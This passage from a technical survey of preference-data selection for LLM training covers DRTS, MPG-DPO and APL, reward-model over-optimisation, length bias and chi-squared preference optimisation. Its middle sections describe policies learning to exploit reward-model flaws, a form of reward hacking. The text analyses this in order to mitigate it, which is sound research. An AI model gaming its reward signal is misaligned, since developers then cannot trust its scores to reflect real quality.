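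4. A large Qwen3 model scores both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average becomes the chosen one.
5. The ensemble trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the next batch begins.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the finished dataset. The model had already been through the supervised stage of Tulu 3. It had written none of the responses in the dataset, so every pair was off-policy.

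The table shows the average difference in judge score between chosen and rejected responses, and the gains in points over the starting model. Policy gains are averages over GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, which tests instruction following. Reward-model gains are on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a model recognises better responses.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Score gap | Policy gain with DPO | Reward-model gain |
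|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

MaxMinLCB is another rule for finding the best response. It picks the candidate with the highest worst-case win rate and pairs it with the opponent that produces that worst case, so it would also compare A with B in the four-candidate example.

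DRTS and DeltaUCB did about as well as finding the best and worst of all 30 responses, but the judge had to score only two. With these rules, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs, using at most one-sixth as many labels. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match ordinary training on the full dataset.

The main results are somewhat optimistic, since Melikidze and colleagues tuned the ensemble's settings for each rule by benchmark score. When they repeated the two new rules with five random seeds, the average policy gains were 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. But the reward-model gains fell to 27.7 and 28.2, which is no better than random pairs.

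The advantage also depends heavily on the loss. With SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of a response, training on random pairs gave a gain of 16.6 points, and DRTS gave 18.1. This difference is small, since repeated SimPO runs also varied by 1.5 points. Switching from DPO to SimPO with random pairs helped more than switching from random pairs to DRTS with DPO, although DRTS reached its best results with far fewer pairs.

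Wide gaps worked well here, but He and colleagues found them harmful with what appears to be the same starting model. The two experiments used different judges, response pools and training settings, and neither shows which difference matters. Melikidze and colleagues did find that the gain from DRTS depends on having weak responses in the pool. When they restricted the pool to its 15 largest models, the gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With only the five largest and five smallest models, it was 9.0.

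### Why low regret gives weak pairs

Thompson sampling and confidence bounds come from the theory of bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB have guarantees on regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. Liu and colleagues define the regret of a pair as

$$R = r(y^*) - \frac{r(y_1) + r(y_2)}{2},$$

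where $y^*$ is the best response. Doubling this gives the sum of the two responses' shortfalls from the best one. Neither shortfall can be negative, so the gap between the two responses is at most $2R$. Any rule that drives the average regret to zero must therefore also drive the average reward gap to zero.

If the means in the four-candidate example are correct, comparing A with B has a regret of 0.2, while comparing A with D has a regret of 1.75. A regret-minimising rule therefore avoids the second pair, even though that pair gives DPO a much clearer preference to learn.

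Liu and colleagues explain that regret matters when a chatbot shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Both answers should be good, because the user has to read them. Paid annotators can compare bad answers without harming anyone, so only the final model matters. Liu and colleagues criticise Dwaracherla and colleagues for using double Thompson sampling, a rule designed for learning from users, in an experiment that measures only how good the final model is.

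That experiment still succeeded, probably because its reward model had to pick the best of 100 responses, and comparisons between strong candidates are good training for that task. ActiveUltraFeedback instead trained the policy directly on the selected pairs. Double Thompson sampling found excellent chosen responses, which scored 4.86 on average, but its rejected responses were nearly as good, averaging 4.58.

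Infomax, which has no regret guarantee, produced poor pairs because it most often selected responses from small, older models. These models are erratic, so the ensemble was least certain about their responses. Infomax's chosen responses averaged 3.67, below the overall average of 4.04 for random pairs.

### Uncertainty from the policy itself

Some methods measure uncertainty in the policy's implicit reward. Das and colleagues' Active Preference Optimization treats each prompt with its pair of responses as an option in a bandit problem and selects for labelling the one whose preference estimate is most uncertain. According to Liu and colleagues, such pure exploration is not the best choice even when only the final model matters.

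ActiveDPO, by Lin and colleagues, adapts the idea to neural networks. According to Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of personalisation, it estimates the uncertainty in the implicit reward difference and uses gradient projection to keep the calculation practical. The gradient of the implicit margin measures how each parameter affects the comparison, so it can serve as the feature difference $d$ in the variance formula for a Bayesian last layer. The matrix in that formula would be far too large for a model with billions of parameters, but compressing each gradient to 1,000 numbers, for example, reduces the matrix to a million entries.

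A gradient-based estimate can distinguish between pairs that have the same margin. If a pair has a margin of 0 but its gradient resembles those of many labelled pairs, the existing labels probably provide good evidence that the two responses are equally good. If the gradient points in a new direction, a label is more likely to be informative.

### Comparisons a user has already settled

Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may be uncertain about a comparison that the user's earlier choices already answer. Their method, MPG-DPO, uses a lightweight evaluator to score responses for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. Each past choice then shows which combination of gains and losses in these scores the user accepts.

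Suppose responses are scored only on accuracy and clarity. In one comparison, a user chose the response that was 0.4 more accurate and 0.2 less clear. In another, the user chose the response that was 0.3 clearer and equally accurate. MPG-DPO assumes that the user would also accept any sum of these differences, with each scaled up or down. The set of all such sums is called the preference cone.

The cone includes a response that is 0.6 more accurate and 0.2 less clear, because this difference equals 1.5 times the first difference plus a third of the second, so the pair doesn't need a label. But if a response is 0.2 more accurate and 0.2 less clear, the earlier choices don't imply a preference either way, so the pair is worth labelling.

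MPG-DPO samples eight responses, discards any that another response confidently beats under the cone, and selects the pair with the strongest evidence on both sides of a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of labels used on pairs containing a response that the cone rules out grows no faster than $\log^2 T$, where $T$ is the total number of labels. They assume that the evaluator's scores are linear in fixed features and that the queried pairs provide enough information about the better alternatives. The guarantee is relative to the learned cone, which noisy labels can distort, and it does not bound the number of labels needed to learn a good policy.

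They tested three 7-billion-parameter models with the same number of labels per method and Kimi K3 as the simulated user. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds:

| Method | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 59.0% | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| XPO | 59.1% | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| APL | 59.1% | 56.9% | 56.4% |
| APL with the extra scores | 59.4% | 57.2% | 56.9% |
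| MPG-DPO | 60.7% | 58.3% | 57.7% |

MPG-DPO gained 1.2 to 1.7 points over online DPO, while APL and XPO gained almost nothing. The extra scores explain only part of this difference, since APL gained less from them. In the Qwen2.5 runs, removing either the filter or the trade-off rule reduced MPG-DPO to about the level of online DPO.

The equal budgets exclude the evaluator's scores and the labelled comparisons that Zhang and colleagues used to build the initial cone. The simulated user also wrote the scoring rubrics, which may have made the scores unusually good predictors of its choices. The experiment shows adaptation to an AI judge's preferences, and individual people may be less consistent.

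### When selection costs more than the labels

Active selection uses extra computation to reduce the number of labels needed, so it makes less sense when the judge is a cheap model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares APL with random pair selection in online DPO. Its version of APL first picks the prompts on which the policy has the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins.

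One cycle of collecting data and updating the policy took 9 seconds with random pairs and 181 seconds with APL, about 20 times as long. The table gives win rates against the starting model on harmlessness prompts, averaged over three seeds. The same judge labelled the training pairs and decided the win rates.

| Model | Skywork judge: random | APL | GPT-5-mini judge: random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
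| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | 68.5% | 65.1% |

APL helped mainly when training was unstable. With DeBERTa, a weak reward model, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 points on standard benchmarks when trained on random pairs and 0.4 points when trained on pairs chosen by APL. The standard deviation across the runs on random pairs was 14.1, which suggests that some collapsed and others did not.

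These results count against only one rule, which is arguably a poor one. Yang and colleagues had already found that pairs with the largest implicit margins were the worst to train on. The entropy measure also sums over all the tokens in a response, so it favours prompts with long answers. Oh and colleagues did not test an ensemble or a rule that seeks variety, and none of their models had more than 7 billion parameters.

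Their timings still show how many labels a rule would have to save. Let the computation in an ordinary cycle cost 1, and let the labels in that cycle cost $c$. If active selection needs a fraction $f$ of the usual cycles, and each takes 20.2 times the computation, it is cheaper only if

$$f < \frac{c+1}{c+20.2}.$$

If labels are free, active selection has to reach the same quality in under 5% of the cycles to be worthwhile. If they cost 10 times as much as the computation, the threshold is 36%, and at 100 times it is 84%. Selection could easily be worthwhile with expert human labels, but rarely would be with labels from a small reward model.

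Melikidze and colleagues estimate that selecting pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback took only 32 GPU hours, compared with 600 for writing all the responses and 600 for judging them. Random selection needs just two of the 30 responses per prompt, so writing and judging them for the full set of prompts would take about 80 GPU hours. DRTS needs all 30 responses but only two judgements per prompt, which would take about 112 GPU hours for a sixth of the prompts. DRTS therefore produces a better policy with one-sixth as many labels, but uses more computation than random selection.

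Once the candidates exist, a developer whose reward model takes little compute to run can score them all and has little need to estimate which scores would be informative. But when Melikidze and colleagues labelled with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model instead of their much larger Qwen3 judge, the resulting policies were significantly worse, even though the Skywork model scored higher on RewardBench 2 (83.9% compared with 74.4%).

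## How reward-model errors limit exploration

A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the responses that exploration produces. The model is trained on past comparisons, so it is most reliable on responses similar to those, but exploration is meant to produce different ones. Choosing the highest-scoring responses makes the problem worse, because it favours responses the model has overrated.

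### Selecting errors along with quality

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores 2.5 above average, but its true quality is only 1.25 above average, and the other 1.25 is error. Error makes up half of the gap however many responses are sampled, because quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores.

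Reward-model errors are probably larger on unfamiliar responses. Suppose the current model writes eight candidates as above, and an exploring policy writes eight more with the same spread of quality but errors with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the best-scoring familiar response has a score of 2.0 and a true quality of 1.0, while the best-scoring unfamiliar one has a score of 3.2 and a true quality of 0.6. Choosing the highest-scoring of all 16 responses selects an unfamiliar one about three times in four, even though the best-scoring familiar one is better on average.

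Independent errors do less damage to the labels in best-against-worst selection. With 16 candidates from the current model, the chosen response is truly better about 99% of the time, compared with 75% for two random responses. A greater danger is an error that affects a whole type of response, because training can then make that type more common. Suppose one response in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model, so that it scores 10 when its true quality is −2:

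| Candidates | Chance of selecting the exploit | Average true quality of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.4 |

As a language model is optimised against a reward model, its average reward score keeps rising, but the quality of its answers eventually falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Any method that makes it easier to find an excellent answer that appears once in a thousand samples can also make it easier to find an equally rare answer that exploits the reward model's errors.

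### A small preference for length

Length bias is a common example of a shared error. Dong and colleagues found that the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt averaged 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. If scores are roughly normal, the highest-scoring of 16 responses is on average longer than the lowest-scoring by 0.2 standard deviations of length with their model and 0.7 with UltraRM-13B. These differences are small, but their direction is the same on average across tens of thousands of pairs.

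The next table adds answer lengths and GSM8K accuracy to the ablation results given earlier. The lengths are averages over answers to Arena-Hard.

| Labels from | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | Length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their reward model | 31.3% | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7% |
| Their reward model with a length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8% |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7% | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9% |

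Dong and colleagues suspect that the penalty lowered the Arena-Hard score because that benchmark, which did not correct for length, favours long answers. As evidence, they note that the UltraRM version beat the concise one on Arena-Hard. But the benchmark's prompts are also more demanding, so the penalty may have lowered the score by removing useful content. The results are consistent with both explanations.

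The reward models also differ in ways other than length. UltraRM-13B scored 62.4 on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, while their own scored 86.4. They suggest that UltraRM may favour code with many comments, which looks helpful but is of little use. Training on UltraRM's labels also gave a lower loss, possibly because simple biases are easy to learn, so a low loss is not evidence that the reward model is good.

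### How far optimisation can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the standard way to measure this problem. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels comparisons, and a smaller proxy model learns from the labels. Researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy and track its gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning roughly follows

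$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training set. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for reward-model over-optimisation also fits DPO-type methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score. Correcting the loss for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Correcting one known bias can leave others that the model learns to exploit.

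How far a policy can usefully move should depend on how many comparisons the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

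$$s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Because rewards are independent, comparisons reveal nothing about responses they do not contain. $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the logarithm comes from choosing the best of that many.

When $p$ is 0.01, the second term is 4.1 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 for 300,000. Collecting 100 times as many labels therefore raises the limit on the gain by only 45%. Moving further than this from the reference model cannot raise the limit, and it gives training more opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors.

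Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0% and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, so the data barely distinguish the first two. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies.

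These results do not directly show how much to explore. The peak was identified using the gold model, so a developer without one would need another way to find it. Aouad and colleagues also fixed the compared pairs in advance and left adaptive collection, where earlier results guide later comparisons, to future work.

### Over-optimisation across rounds

Developers can retrain the reward model between rounds on responses from the current policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds with reinforcement learning. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied preferences on 1,000 prompts per round.

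The proxy's scores moved closer to the gold scores in each round, and the policy's gold score improved. Gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. In the first round, gold scores collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high divergence.

Wolf and colleagues also varied what carried over between rounds:

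- **Preference data.** Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the latest batch, or a sample of constant size from all batches, still improved on a single round but by less.
- **Reward models.** With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models did no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling all the data by round four.
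- **Starting policy.** Restarting from the fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

Continuing to train from damaged weights also limits exploration, because prolonged optimisation has already reduced the policy's entropy. Dong and colleagues saw no loss from continuing, but they used DPO with a fixed reference and never changed their reward model. Wolf and colleagues used very small models, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

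### Optimism and pessimism

The exploration bonuses described earlier need later labels to correct their optimism. A fixed dataset provides none, so theory supports pessimism instead, which means valuing an uncertain response at the low end of the range consistent with the data.

The KL penalty might seem to provide this caution, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that it is too weak. Let $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a response's probability ratio. The reward model's average error on the new policy's responses is an average over the reference model's responses weighted by $z$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

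$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\text{error}^2]}.$$

The average of $z^2$ therefore limits how much the error can grow. Apart from constants, this average is the chi-squared divergence. Raising a response's probability from 0.01% to 10% adds 100 to the average of $z^2$ but only 0.7 nats to the KL divergence.

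Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, penalises both divergences. It changes DPO by replacing $\log z$ in the implicit margin with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

and it clips the margin to a fixed range. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL penalty alone allows the ideal policy to make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. With the extra penalty, the limit is around 11, up to a constant factor.

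Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four responses. The calculation below applies it to 100 labelled pairs with $\beta$ at 0.1. The learner starts with the information that one of B and C has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. But 13% of the time neither appears in the data, so there is no basis for choosing between them, and in this example the learner wrongly selects C.

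| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference model | DPO | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference model. It also lowers the probability of both A and D, the only responses in the data, as happened in many of the offline experiments described earlier.

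If the learner had guessed correctly, DPO would have scored 0.80 and the chi-squared method 0.50. If both guesses are equally likely, the two methods have about the same average, so in this example pessimism only protects against the bad outcome. If new labels are available, DPO's wrong guess is also useful, because the policy now produces C most of the time and comparisons with A will eventually show that C is worse. That gives the learner a reason to try B.

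With $n$ pairs, the chi-squared method is guaranteed to learn a policy whose reward falls short of that of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most an amount that shrinks as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the responses of $\pi^*$. It can therefore nearly match any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO, which amounts to reversing the sign of XPO's bonus, does not give such a guarantee in general.

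Guarding against reward-model errors can also suppress the responses exploration is meant to find. In the earlier example, the model writes an excellent answer once in a thousand samples. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy under the KL penalty writes that answer 96% of the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 0.9%, even if the learner knows the reward exactly. A smaller $\beta$ would make the answer more frequent again but weaken the protection against reward-model errors.

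### When the judge never changes

Many "online" experiments use a fixed reward model, so the new labels the policy receives contain no new information about what people prefer. Suppose the reward model wrongly rates C above A. Whenever the policy explores C and it is compared with A, the label will favour C, so exploration will reinforce the mistake.

Sampling and scoring a response resolves any uncertainty about its reward-model score, so optimism about unsampled responses is reasonable. But the reward model's scores may also differ from people's judgements. Further scoring cannot detect these errors, because the reward model's training data stay fixed however many rounds follow, so pessimism is more appropriate for this second kind of uncertainty. A developer could combine optimism and pessimism by sampling widely but labelling each response with a cautious estimate of its reward, such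 as the lower bound from an ensemble of reward models.

A frozen reward model can still be useful. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, an online policy beat an offline one even though the model labelling its responses had learned from the same preference data as the offline policy. Dong and colleagues conjecture that reward models generalise better than policies. If so, scoring new responses transfers to the policy what the reward model has already learned. But Kim and colleagues' proof of fast convergence assumes an exact judge, and they warn that repeated training on one AI judge can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

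### Correcting the judge

Retraining the reward model on new human comparisons addresses the problem most directly. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest also keeping the old comparisons, although training then takes more compute each round. The new labels must come from people or a better judge, because a reward model retrained on its own labels would only relearn its errors.

Ensembles of reward models require no new labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed them partly because larger reward models and more data, which also reduce over-optimisation, are not always available. The benefit of an ensemble depends on how independent its models' errors are. In the example where quality and error have equal variance, averaging four models with independent errors raises the share of the selected advantage that is real from 50%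 to 80%. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging four raises it to only 62%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

People can also check a sample of responses for errors that every model shares. They find more by checking the responses that selection favours. In the earlier example with one exploit per thousand responses, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including an exploit. If each of the 200 is instead the highest-scoring of 16 responses, the chance rises to 96%.

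Dong and colleagues could reach 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, well above the scores of the model they presented, but results on academic tests then dropped significantly. They chose the lower-scoring model partly by having people evaluate answers to randomly selected prompts.
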